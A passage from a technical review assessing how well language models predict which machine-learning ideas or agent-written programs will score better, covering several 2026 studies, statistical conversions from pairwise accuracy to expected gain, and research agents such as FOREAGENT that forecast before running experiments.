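P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), with *s* = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

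Here *a* and *b* are the features of the two ideas, and the weights *w* come from the language model's training pairs. Swapping the ideas only changes the sign of *s*, so the classifier picks the same idea in either order and its score can be compared directly with the language model's. If the classifier reached 70%, a language model's 77% would be much less impressive.

The language model's accuracy on the pairs the classifier gets wrong would be more informative. This is the usual split, but with all the measured cues combined into one. The forecaster with 21 cues would score 0% on those pairs. A language model that scored well above half would have to be using information that the surface features don't contain.

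Single rules are not an adequate substitute for a classifier fitted to the same pairs as the language model, because the classifier would find whichever rules work on those pairs. Zheng and colleagues used a rule that prefers the more complex program, and it did little better than chance on agents' code. Simple rules also perform differently on different sets of candidates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) used them to check whether a trained judge was needed. Choosing the shortest code patch scored 62.8% on patches written by one model and 29.4% on patches written by another.

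Comparing two baselines would reduce the bias towards a paper's own method, because researchers have less reason to favour either baseline. But a model may have read about two well-known methods many times, so leakage is a risk. New benchmarks help with this because researchers who introduce one often test a range of existing methods on it without proposing their own. The model could not have read these new results, though it could still know which method is generally stronger.

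Comparing equally new ideas would remove most of the advantage of guessing dates. Wen and colleagues already have some pairs published within three months of each other, and could easily report how many there are and the accuracy on them. Pairs in which both ideas are new but only one belongs to the authors reporting the comparison should be counted separately, because those authors still have a stake in the result. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs papers from the same subfield and a similar period, and also runs comparisons that match the topic and the context of authors and institutions.

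A tester could also have one language model rewrite both ideas to the same template and length, without phrases such as "unlike existing methods". If the predictor remained accurate on the rewritten ideas, its accuracy would not depend much on style. Someone would have to check the rewritten versions against the originals, because about 8% of the leaderboard summaries contained errors when a model first wrote them. Rewriting also can't hide that one method clearly extends the other, so this check can't replace the comparison of baselines.

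Running new ideas and keeping the failures avoids the publication filter. Bansal and colleagues had language models propose and run 288 changes to working programs, asking for half to improve the score and half to worsen it. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the ideas they analysed. This design introduces another possible cue, the intention behind each idea. The proposals had to be plausible, but a forecaster might still recognise one intended to worsen the score. However, many ideas moved the score in the opposite direction from the one requested, and a forecaster that relied only on intention would get all of those wrong.

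## Testing on new ideas that were run for the purpose

Testing on new ideas avoids leaked results, because a model cannot have had access to unpublished results. If researchers keep the failures, it also avoids publication bias. But someone has to run every experiment, so researchers have either used a few dozen ideas that each took weeks of work or had agents run hundreds of small changes that each took minutes.

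### Thirty-three ideas against their baselines

Wen and colleagues used projects from the study in which researchers carried out proposals written by people and by a language model. They had 35 ideas for new prompting methods, about half from each source, and each had taken about 103 hours of work. They summarized each method from its implementer's short paper, paired it with its baseline, and dropped pairs that tied. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval correctly predicted the better method in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs (63.6%).

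Few of these projects were dropped because of their results. Si and colleagues recruited 66 participants, and 43 finished. Of the rest, one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others stopped for personal reasons. People may be quicker to drop out when a project is going badly, but dropping out selects for good results much less than publication does. Several participants later turned their projects into papers, but too late for the papers to be in GPT-4.1's training data. Si and colleagues have since released all their data, so the same ideas are no longer a safe test for newer models.

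The descriptions are a weaker part of the test because they came from papers written after the experiments. An author who knows that a method failed may describe it more cautiously, even in passages that mention no results. Using the original proposals would have reduced this risk.

The sample is also very small. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 78%. Someone who guessed at random but gave the same answer in both orders would get 21 or more right 8% of the time. The result is slightly stronger evidence against guessing if the two-order rule applied here too. Under that rule, if the system changed its answer on one pair in ten, guessing would average 45% and would get 21 or more right 2.4% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the answer changed. The system probably did better than guessing, but the test doesn't clearly rule guessing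 out.

Every pair sets a new idea against a baseline, so a forecaster could also always pick the baseline or always pick the new idea. One of these two rules must get at least 17 of the 33 pairs right. If either side won at least 21 pairs, the rule that always picks that side would match or beat the system. Even if each result were a coin toss, the better rule would average 57% accuracy, and one side would win at least 21 pairs 16% of the time.

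Wen and colleagues do not report the split, but the reviewers' scores suggest that neither side won overwhelmingly. Across all 43 projects, the average effectiveness score was 4.4, a little below 5, the score for mixed results with very small gains. Small differences therefore probably decided many of the pairs, which makes the labels less reliable.

The score is well below the 77% the same system reached on published pairs. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 77% would do this badly about 6% of the time, so the drop could be bad luck. The system would also score lower here if part of its 77% came from recognizing the authors' own method, because that method no longer wins by default.

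### Programs written by agents

Agents can produce new candidates much more cheaply. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,329 working programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past competitions on the website Kaggle. They removed duplicates and limited how many programs used the most common methods, which left 895. They then paired programs written for the same task and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 18,438 pairs.

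The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%. Guessing would score 50%, and the better program was listed first about as often as second. A language model also rated each program's complexity from 1 to 10 on its code, model architecture and data processing. Always choosing the program rated more complex scored 50.8%.

Like the leaderboard pairs, these pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each program appears in many of them. Eleven tasks with 50 programs each supply almost three quarters of the pairs. A more cautious estimate counts each task once. Over the 20 tasks with at least 200 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 58.6%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 64%, which is still better than chance.

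DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy ranged from 76.4% on judging the similarity of patent phrases to 38.7% on predicting forest cover from map data, and it was below 50% on six of the 20 tasks. GPT-5.1 also did badly on forest cover, at 42.7%, so both models may be making the same error about which methods suit that task. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more accurate overall, but each model was ahead on ten of the 20 tasks.

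Many pairs might be easy because they compare an agent's rough first draft with its polished final version. To check this, Zheng and colleagues separated pairs from the same agent run from pairs from different runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.4% on same-run pairs and 61.7% on different-run pairs, so comparisons between drafts and final versions do not explain its success.

### What the data report adds

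The models also read GPT-5.1's report on each task's data, which put the output of an analysis script into words. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helped on the full set of pairs, using DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Information besides the task description | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Code only | 56.7% |
| Code and irrelevant context | 56.8% |
| Code and the script's numerical output | 59.0% |
| Code and the written report | 61.3% |

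The control, a mismatched report, gave almost exactly the same accuracy as no report. The gain must therefore come from information about the right dataset, rather than from a longer prompt or general advice about data encouraging the model to think more carefully. With the code alone, the model already had most of its advantage over guessing.

Zheng and colleagues call the report "verified", but the person who checked it confirmed only that the script had run without errors, and nobody had to confirm that the written conclusions followed from the numbers. GPT-5.1 was instructed not to recommend any method, but it came close in the sample report on the patent task, where it wrote that large sequence models may be wasted on such short phrases. Some of the gain from putting the numbers into words may therefore come from a second model's opinion. Having DeepSeek-V3.2 write its own reports would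 show how much of the gain comes from that.

Reasoning mattered about as much as the report. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 55.9% when it answered directly and 61.3% when it reasoned first.

Zheng and colleagues tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters, and accuracy hardly rose beyond 30 billion. They conclude that size alone is not enough. That may be right, but the models also differed in their training, and some were specialized for code. At least four were built to answer without long reasoning, so the pattern might differ in a family of reasoning models. The result is also weak evidence about models released since.

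### Even running the code leaves doubt

An agent that runs its programs usually can't see the final test score, so it sets aside part of the training data and uses it to give each program a *validation score*. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs of programs. Hours of computing therefore beat guessing by 22 percentage points, and the forecast achieved about half of that improvement in seconds.

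The 72.2% figure is not a ceiling for prediction, although the study treats it as one. Validation scores can mislead when an agent has tuned its program to the validation data, or when that data differs from the test data. A forecaster that noticed such a problem could correct the validation score, so combining the forecast with the score might work better than using either alone. The real ceiling depends on how often the winner would change if someone ran both programs again, which the study does not measure.

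### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal and colleagues asked for a predicted score instead of a choice. On each of eight Kaggle tasks, they started from a program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard, which left room for the score to rise or fall. Three language models each proposed four changes to this program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, for a total of 288 ideas across the eight tasks.

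Half of these ideas were meant to worsen the score while still looking plausible. Each model implemented its own ideas, in runs of at most 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues left out 19 ideas because a run failed or a forecaster gave no usable prediction, and analyzed the other 269.

Five models then predicted the new score, given the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it. Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, to combine tasks with different metrics. The last column is calculated from their figures.

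| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. For Claude Opus 5.5 the correlation is 0.70, so its forecasts account for 49% of the variance in outcomes. The two models at the bottom did much worse than the others, and both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

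Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate the size of changes. For ideas that improved the score by 2σ, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Their conclusion describes the results correctly, but any imperfect forecaster would show the same pattern, however well calibrated. Extreme results usually depend partly on luck or on details that nobody could foresee, so sensible forecasts are less extreme than results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have exactly 0.49σ in the fourth column, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.61σ.

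Someone deciding what to run has only the forecast, and needs to know what result to expect from it. That is the last column, which follows from

slope of actual on predicted = R² / slope of predicted on actual.

When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ. By this measure, all five models overestimated the changes, and reducing their forecasts by 20% to 40% would correct for this.

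### How hard was it to get the direction right?

The predictions of whether an idea would improve or worsen the score were right for 82% of ideas. That is less impressive next to the results on pairs than it sounds, because always answering "worse" would be right about 57% of the time, not 50%. About 43% of the ideas improved the score. Of those intended to help, 88% from Claude Fable 5.1 did so, compared with 62% from GPT-6 Astra and 52% from Kimi K3. Of those intended to harm, 15% from each of the first two models and 27% from Kimi K3 improved it anyway.

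About 74% of the ideas had an effect in the direction their proposer intended. This is a measure of how well the proposing models predicted the direction, though they could choose ideas whose effects seemed easy to predict. The forecasters were not told the intended direction, and the proposals were not supposed to reveal it. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were still right eight points more often than the proposers, while GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's were right less often.

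Including harmful ideas probably raises R² as well, because telling a likely improvement from a likely mistake is easier than ranking several likely improvements. An agent trying to raise a score mostly has to do the ranking. R² for only the ideas intended to help would be a better guide to practical use, and anyone could calculate it from the data Bansal and colleagues have released.

Many of the ideas barely changed the score. When the change was smaller than 0.25σ, its direction may have depended on how the data happened to be split into training and test sets. All five models did better when Bansal and colleagues excluded these ideas.

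### Good on one task and poor on another

The results differ widely between tasks. R² for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. R² for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, and one or two extreme results can largely determine R², so some of this spread is probably due to chance.

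One such extreme result comes from a task about predicting which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding the column "giver_username_if_known", which improved the score by 2.75σ, presumably because a request with a known giver must have succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54σ. The correct forecast required noticing that the column reveals part of the answer. That skill is useful for an agent in a competition but has little to do with judging research ideas.

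GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to worsen the score on the dog breed task. The change was a tenfold increase in the starting classifier's regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted that the score would worsen, by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1σ. Comparing predictions from two strong models does not reveal an error they share.

### Code, reasoning and implementation

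To get closer to prediction before implementation, Bansal and colleagues removed the code for the proposed change and left only its description. The three strongest models then did worse, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Claude Opus 5.5. Its total gain from the description-only prompt to the fullest prompt was clearly larger than the noise. Even with the least information, the forecasters saw the current program and its score, which a researcher starting a new project would not have.

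More reasoning also helped only the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra.

The check on implementation covered three of the tasks. Two models' versions of the same idea gave similar results in 58 of 66 cases. This supports predicting an idea's results from its description, but it doesn't measure random variation between runs. The 25 identical scores suggest that both versions often used the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Ideas with almost no effect will also give similar results whoever implements them. The models' lack of bias towards their own ideas is more reassuring, since an agent will usually be judging its own proposals.

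Bansal and colleagues ran each idea in the main dataset only once, and acknowledge that they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could do. *TasteVal* estimates the error that no forecaster could avoid on its own tasks. It finds that models have closed half the gap between that error and the error of a simple forecast that repeats the last score in a run. Repeating the *best* score so far lowers the simple forecast's error from 0.608 to 0.561 on the study's scale, so part of that progress requires very little judgement.

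### New ideas on familiar tasks

The programs in both Kaggle studies were new, but the competitions are old and public, so a model's training data may include discussions of which methods won. The model could then predict a new program's result from what it memorized about the task.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested a related problem, whether a language model could predict the benchmark scores of other models from a few similar examples. The language model did well when it could see the real names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, it was less accurate than a statistical method that used only the table of known scores.

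*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) avoids the problem by generating artificial datasets that no one could have read about. The forecaster sees the program that creates the data, along with several recipes for training a neural network, and must choose the recipe with the best final result. However, artificial data may not resemble the data researchers care about. Background knowledge of a well-known benchmark is also legitimate for someone working on it, but it becomes a problem when a study uses the resulting accuracy to predict how a model will do on a new task.

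*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) started from very recent papers, giving six models seven language processing papers that had first appeared in August and September 2026. The models proposed 415 small experiments inspired by the papers, set a threshold for each result, and gave a probability that the result would pass it. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including those the proposing model had ranked last, and produced results for 412.

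The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), a modest improvement over the 0.240 of a forecaster that used only the pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which read only the paper and the planned experiments, did about equally well, so the proposer gained no measurable advantage from its own reading and literature search.

The results depend partly on where each model set its threshold. In one case, four proposals tested nearly the same claim, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A model can therefore make its own experiments easier to predict by choosing very low or very high thresholds. Kanke also compares each model's forecasts with those of other models on the same experiments, which avoids giving a model credit for choosing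 such thresholds.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

The main results come from different problems, and the score that requires no judgement also differs:

| Study | Best result | What the model compares | Information | Score without judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 63.6% | A new method and its baseline | Descriptions and related papers | About 50%, or more if one side usually won |
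| Zheng and colleagues | 61.5% | Two complete programs | Code and a data report | 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 82% | A program before and after a change | Code, current score and the change | About 57% |

The results are still hard to compare after they are converted to the same unit. If predicted and actual changes followed a bell curve, the correlation of 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5 would mean that it could put about 75% of random pairs of changes in the right order, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, also on Kaggle tasks. The gap could reflect the newer model, but Claude Opus 5.5 also knew the current score, and half of its candidates were meant to fail. Measuring progress between the two models would require testing both on the same pairs with the same information.

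A trivial rule can also get a high score. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) showed models the first 20% of two language model training runs and asked which would end with the lower error. When the runs differed in learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the models ordered every pair correctly, but so did a rule that always picked the run that was ahead at that point. GPT-5.6 Sol beat this rule on pairs that differed by a change to the code, but a rule that always chose the run without the change got those pairs right too. The test of 33 prompting ideas lacks a comparison with a rule that always chooses the baseline.

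### Small experiments and single runs

Noise in the results makes forecasters look worse than they are. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a forecaster that is right on 65% of pairs will score 62%. Repeating even a small sample of the experiments with different random seeds would show how large this effect is.

Zheng and colleagues kept only programs that ran successfully, and Bansal and colleagues excluded failed runs from their analysis, so their results don't show whether a forecaster can predict failures. Crashes and timeouts also waste an agent's budget, and a forecaster that could predict them would be useful even if it could not rank the programs that work.

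The experiments that agents ran were also small. Those in the Bansal study took at most 15 minutes, and most of Kanke's took no more than 45 minutes on a single GPU. None involved training a large language model for weeks, the kind of run where a good forecast would save the most. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so a forecaster could predict short runs well and still choose badly among expensive ones.

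## What a given accuracy is worth when choosing among many ideas

A researcher with ten ideas and the budget to run one needs to know how much better the forecaster's top choice will be than an idea picked at random. Pairwise accuracy does not measure this directly, and none of the studies converts it into an expected gain. The conversion below is new, but both of its steps use standard results about the normal distribution.

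### From accuracy to correlation

Suppose each idea has a predicted score and a true score, which is the result of running it. Assume the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud of points. Their correlation *r* is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect.

For two random ideas, the forecaster picks the better one if the difference in predicted scores has the same sign as the difference in true scores. These differences also have correlation *r*, and two normal quantities with that correlation share a sign with probability

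accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which gives *r* = sin(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

To see why, we can treat each pair of ideas as a random direction on a compass. The true difference between the ideas is positive in one half of the compass, and the predicted difference is positive in another half, rotated from the first by an angle whose cosine is *r*. The prediction ranks the pair wrongly only in the two wedges where exactly one of these differences is positive. If *r* is 0, the angle is 90 degrees, so the wedges cover half the compass and the accuracy is 50%.

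DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy of 61.5% on agents' programs corresponds to an *r* of about 0.35. The best fine-tuned models' headline accuracy of 77% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.75.

### From correlation to expected gain

If true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best of two random ideas is on average 0.56 above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. These figures are the expected maximum of two, five and ten normal draws. The highest of ten *predicted* scores is also 1.54 standard deviations above the average prediction, but part of that lead is forecasting error. On average, the idea's true score is only *r* times as far above the mean:

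expected gain = *r* × expected maximum of *n* normal draws.

| Pairwise accuracy | *r* | Gain from running the top idea of ten | Random ideas to run for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1 to 2 |
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.54 | about 2 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 3 to 4 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | about 5 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 | 8 to 9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the researcher runs several random ideas and keeps the best. A forecaster with 61.5% accuracy therefore saves about half the runs, and one with 77% accuracy saves about four in five. If the ideas' results have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the gains are about 1.1 and 2.3 points over the average idea, not over the current best method. If most of the ideas make results worse, the top choice may too.

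Adding more candidates helps an accurate forecaster much more than a weak one. Among 100 ideas, the best is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. A forecaster with 61.5% accuracy would then pick an idea about as good as the best of three random ones, and a forecaster with 77% accuracy would pick one about as good as the best of twenty. In Foster and colleagues' tests on past agent runs, the lead of their forecaster's pick over the average candidate also grew with the number of candidates.

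The table also assumes that running an idea reveals its true score. On Kaggle tasks, an agent sees only a validation score, and Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the higher validation score is the better one in 72.2% of pairs. By the same formula, that accuracy implies a correlation of 0.64 between validation and test scores, so running all ten programs and keeping the best would gain 0.99 instead of 1.54. The forecast gains 0.54 with a single run. To match that using validation scores, an agent would have to run about three random programs, compared with two if runs revealed true scores.

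### The square-root rule

Bansal and colleagues give a related rule for forecasts of a numerical score. Under a simple Gaussian model, the idea with the highest forecast achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. This is the same formula, since √R² is the correlation *r* and the best idea's gain is the expected maximum. They put this share at 70% for Claude Opus 5.5, at 64% and 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and at 42% and 36% for the two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

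With ten ideas, a forecaster who achieved 70% of the possible gain over random choice would gain about 1.08 standard deviations on average. The chance of picking the best idea would be lower than 70%, because a forecaster can miss the best idea and still pick a good one.

The rule also shows that R² can understate how useful a forecaster is. Kimi K3's forecasts explain only 13% of the variance in outcomes, but choosing its top-ranked idea would capture more than a third of the available gain. Its correlation of 0.36 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 62%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's. Underestimating every change by the same proportion does not reduce this gain, because the order of the ideas stays the same.

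Accuracy would probably be below 70% on a real pool of candidates, because half of the ideas in the study were meant to worsen the score.

### Ranking longer lists

Zheng and colleagues tested lists directly by having DeepSeek-V3.2 rank two to five programs for the same task. The last column shows how often the best program would be picked under the normal model, given the accuracy on pairs.

| Programs in the list | Picked the best | Chance | Normal model |
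|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 50% | 61% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25% | 39% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20% | 34% |

Most of the drop from 61.3% to 31.1% occurs because any imperfect forecaster is more likely to miss the best program in a longer list. The real shortfall is the three or four percentage points between the observed results and the normal model. Zheng and colleagues, however, call the drop a scalability defect and conclude that the forecasting model "lacks global discrimination capability".

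The rank correlations support this reading. They are between 0.22 and 0.25 for every list length. Zheng and colleagues describe this as notably low, but an accuracy of 61.3% on lists of two gives an average rank correlation of about 0.23, because each list scores 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is wrong. The normal model would give 0.25 to 0.28 for the longer lists. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as weak at forecasting longer lists as it was at forecasting pairs. It put all five programs in exactly the right order 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance.

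Longer lists also help only if the added candidates are as good as the rest. In a side experiment, Foster and colleagues had GPT-5 and a smaller model choose a final solution from lists of the two to ten solutions with the best validation scores. Both models chose worse solutions as the list grew, because each added solution had a lower validation score than those already on it.

### Comparing in pairs

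An agent can also find a winner from pairwise choices alone. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a study of how to select among a model's answers, describes the two usual formats. A knockout needs only *n* − 1 comparisons, but its result depends on the draw, while a round-robin compares every pair. For ten ideas, a knockout takes 9 comparisons and a round-robin takes 45.

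Whether the extra comparisons are worth making depends on whether the same errors recur in each one. In the normal model, each idea has one predicted score, so an overrated idea is overrated in every comparison, and the same idea wins in both formats. If the errors were instead independent across comparisons, a round-robin would average out many of them. At 61.5% accuracy per comparison, it would raise the correlation from 0.35 to about 0.52 and the gain from 0.54 to about 0.8. Real forecasters probably make both kinds of error. Testing the same forecaster in both formats on ideas with known results would show how much a round-robin adds.

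### Missing near-ties and changed answers

The conversion needs ordinary accuracy on random pairs, including very close ones. Many published figures are something else.

Mule and colleagues kept only pairs with gaps near one, two or three standard deviations, which are easier on average than random pairs. The normal model can correct for this. For two ideas whose true scores differ by *d* standard deviations, it gives an accuracy of

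Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. With the test's mix of gaps, 77.1% implies a correlation of about 0.59, not 0.75. The same model would get about 70% of random pairs right, and its top choice of ten would gain 0.91 instead of 1.15.

Swap-consistent accuracy has the opposite effect, because it counts as wrong any answer that changes when the two ideas are swapped. The label-trained Qwen3's accuracy averaged 79.9% over the two orders. With both corrections, its correlation is about 0.64 and its gain is 0.98, slightly less than the gain from taking the best of four random ideas. These figures are approximate because leaderboard scores don't follow a bell curve.

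The scoring rule matters more for weaker models. GPT-5's swap-consistent accuracy of 61.1% would give a gain of 0.53, but its average accuracy of 66.6% gives 0.77, before any correction for missing near-ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's swap-consistent accuracy was 40.7%, which the formula converts to a negative correlation. That would imply a researcher should run the idea the model ranked last, even though its average accuracy was 61%, which is above chance.

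Even the corrected figure for Qwen3 overstates how much it would help a researcher whose candidates are all new, because part of its accuracy comes from recognising which idea in a pair is newer. On same-year pairs in the hard tier, where gaps are about one standard deviation, it scored 62.8%. That implies a correlation of about 0.42 and a gain of 0.65 standard deviations, slightly more than the average gain from taking the better of two random ideas. There were only 148 such pairs, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

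The 77.0% that Wen and colleagues report is harder to correct. They dropped pairs in which the two ideas won equally often, which probably removed some closely matched pairs, but they don't report how much the ideas in the remaining pairs differed in performance. The 61.5% from Zheng and colleagues needs hardly any correction. Judging by the number of programs per task, they kept about 98% of all possible pairs, and they showed each pair in one order.

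Two results from Foster and colleagues suggest how much near-ties can matter. GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 64.7% of pairs when they left near-ties out, which gives an expected gain of 0.68, and in 59.0% when they kept them in, which gives 0.43. Near-ties may not explain the whole difference, because the first test also gave GPT-5 as much reasoning and context as possible.

### When a few ideas hold most of the gain

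In the normal model, missing the best idea does little harm because the second best is usually almost as good. Research results may be more lopsided. Bansal and colleagues found that most changes had only a modest effect, while a few changed the score by more than two standard deviations.

In an extreme case, one idea in ten works and the other nine do nothing. A forecaster that prefers the working idea to any given dud 61.5% of the time, with normally distributed errors, would rank it first in about 18% of such pools. Running two ideas chosen at random would find it slightly more often, in 20% of pools. A forecaster with 77% accuracy would rank it first in about 36% of pools, which is equal to between three and four random runs, compared with five when the gains are less concentrated. Accuracy is therefore worth less when the gains are concentrated, and the loss is greater for the better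 forecaster.

A forecaster can also rank ideas well overall and still miss the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 choose three changes from pools of sixteen. They measured *regret*, which is how much better the best change in the pool was than the best of the three chosen. For two of their research settings, in which Claude had no records of earlier experiments, the table compares the fall in regret with what the normal model would roughly predict.

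| Setting | Rank correlation | Fall in regret compared with random choice | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model, Marin | 0.42 | 93% | about 55% |
| Making a model generate text faster | 0.54 | 16% | about 70% |

The benefit was much smaller in the setting with the higher rank correlation. This may be because the speed tests scored any configuration that damaged the model's quality as zero. A forecaster that recognised these failures would get a good rank correlation without knowing which of the remaining configurations was fastest. The test sets had only 71 and 98 changes, so a few top results could also largely determine the regret.

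Regret is more useful than pairwise accuracy for choosing experiments. A study that reports only pairwise accuracy could also report regret without running more experiments, because it already includes results for every idea.

### Errors that similar ideas share

A forecaster can do harm on some tasks even if its average accuracy is good. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 76.4% accurate on matching patent phrases, so its top choice among ten candidates would be 1.13 standard deviations better than the average idea. Its accuracy on predicting forest cover was only 38.7%, which implies a correlation of −0.35, and its top choice would be about 0.53 standard deviations *worse* than average. An agent working on a single task gets the accuracy for that task, and it can't know in advance whether the forecaster will help or harm.

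An agent's candidate ideas are often variations on one approach, and a forecaster that overrates that approach will rank many of them near the top. Running the top three then protects less against a forecasting mistake than running three unrelated ideas would, because all three can fail for the same reason. The agent can reduce this risk by limiting how many of the chosen ideas use the same approach, or by using one run to test an idea picked at random. The random run also produces a result for an idea the forecaster might have rejected, and the agent needs such results to measure how good the forecaster is.

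## Research agents that predict before they run

Research agents normally work in a loop, proposing, running and revising one program at a time. AIDE, one of the two agents used to build the corpus from Zheng and colleagues, writes some first drafts, then repeatedly picks an existing program and either fixes a bug in it or tries to improve it. It keeps its attempts in a tree, where each revised program branches from the one it came from.

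Before each run, the agent proposes several changes instead of one, and a forecaster picks the most promising. The agent runs only that change and still uses its measured score to decide whether to build on it. A forecaster could also help choose which existing program to extend or which to submit at the end, but the agent already has measured scores for those choices.

This adds more ideas to the loop and a choice among them. Ji and Ding (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Rehearse*. Their agent tried to improve the training program of a small language model called nanochat, and they ran five searches of 100 half-hour experiments for each version of the loop. The ordinary loop lowered the model's prediction error by 7.1% on average. When the agent proposed five changes and ran the first, the average reduction was 6.9%, so the extra ideas did not help by themselves. When a language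 model compared the five and picked one, the reduction was 8.4%.

### FOREAGENT

Zheng and colleagues added a forecast to AIDE's improvement step and called the result FOREAGENT. At each step, FOREAGENT writes ten candidate programs, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 compares them in pairs after reading the data report. The model gives each choice a confidence score from 0 to 1, and FOREAGENT uses only choices that score at least 0.7. (On the stored pairs, higher-scoring choices had been correct more often.) FOREAGENT then runs the top candidate.

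The comparison with AIDE covered five scientific tasks from MLE-bench. Each agent ran three 12-hour searches per task. The score is the share of human competitors on the old leaderboard that the agent beat.

| Task | AIDE | FOREAGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of mRNA vaccines | 100% | 100% |
| Telling icebergs from ships on radar | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| Pressure in a ventilator | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Finding cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8% | 87.7% |
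| Finding cancer in tissue images | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Average | 69.5% | 73.9% |

The paper reports this as a 6% relative gain, which is a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Four fifths of that difference comes from the cactus task. AIDE's three searches on that task had a standard deviation of 16 points, so one unlucky search could account for much of the gap. On two other tasks, AIDE already beat at least 99% of the competitors and had almost no room to improve.

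Another experiment in the same study suggests that the results are noisy. When FOREAGENT ran the top two candidates in each round instead of one, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE without any forecasts. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading validation scores, since every extra run is another chance to accept a program that only looks better. That may be part of the explanation, but it would be odd for one extra run per round to lower the average by ten points when the whole forecasting system raised it by only four. If chance can produce a drop that large, it could also have produced the gain.

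FOREAGENT also reached its best result in about a sixth of the time AIDE took, on average. An agent that gets stuck early also reaches its best result early, so this figure means little without the final scores. FOREAGENT's final scores were mostly as good as AIDE's or better, so the speed-up is probably real, though it may not be sixfold.

The most convincing evidence comes from individual steps in the search. Of FOREAGENT's attempts to improve a program, 53.5% raised the hidden test score, compared with 30.4% of AIDE's. That difference is more than four times its standard error, as estimated from the spread across the 15 searches. The two agents were improving different programs, so some of the difference may reflect how much room for improvement those programs had left.

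### Fifteen candidates and a knockout

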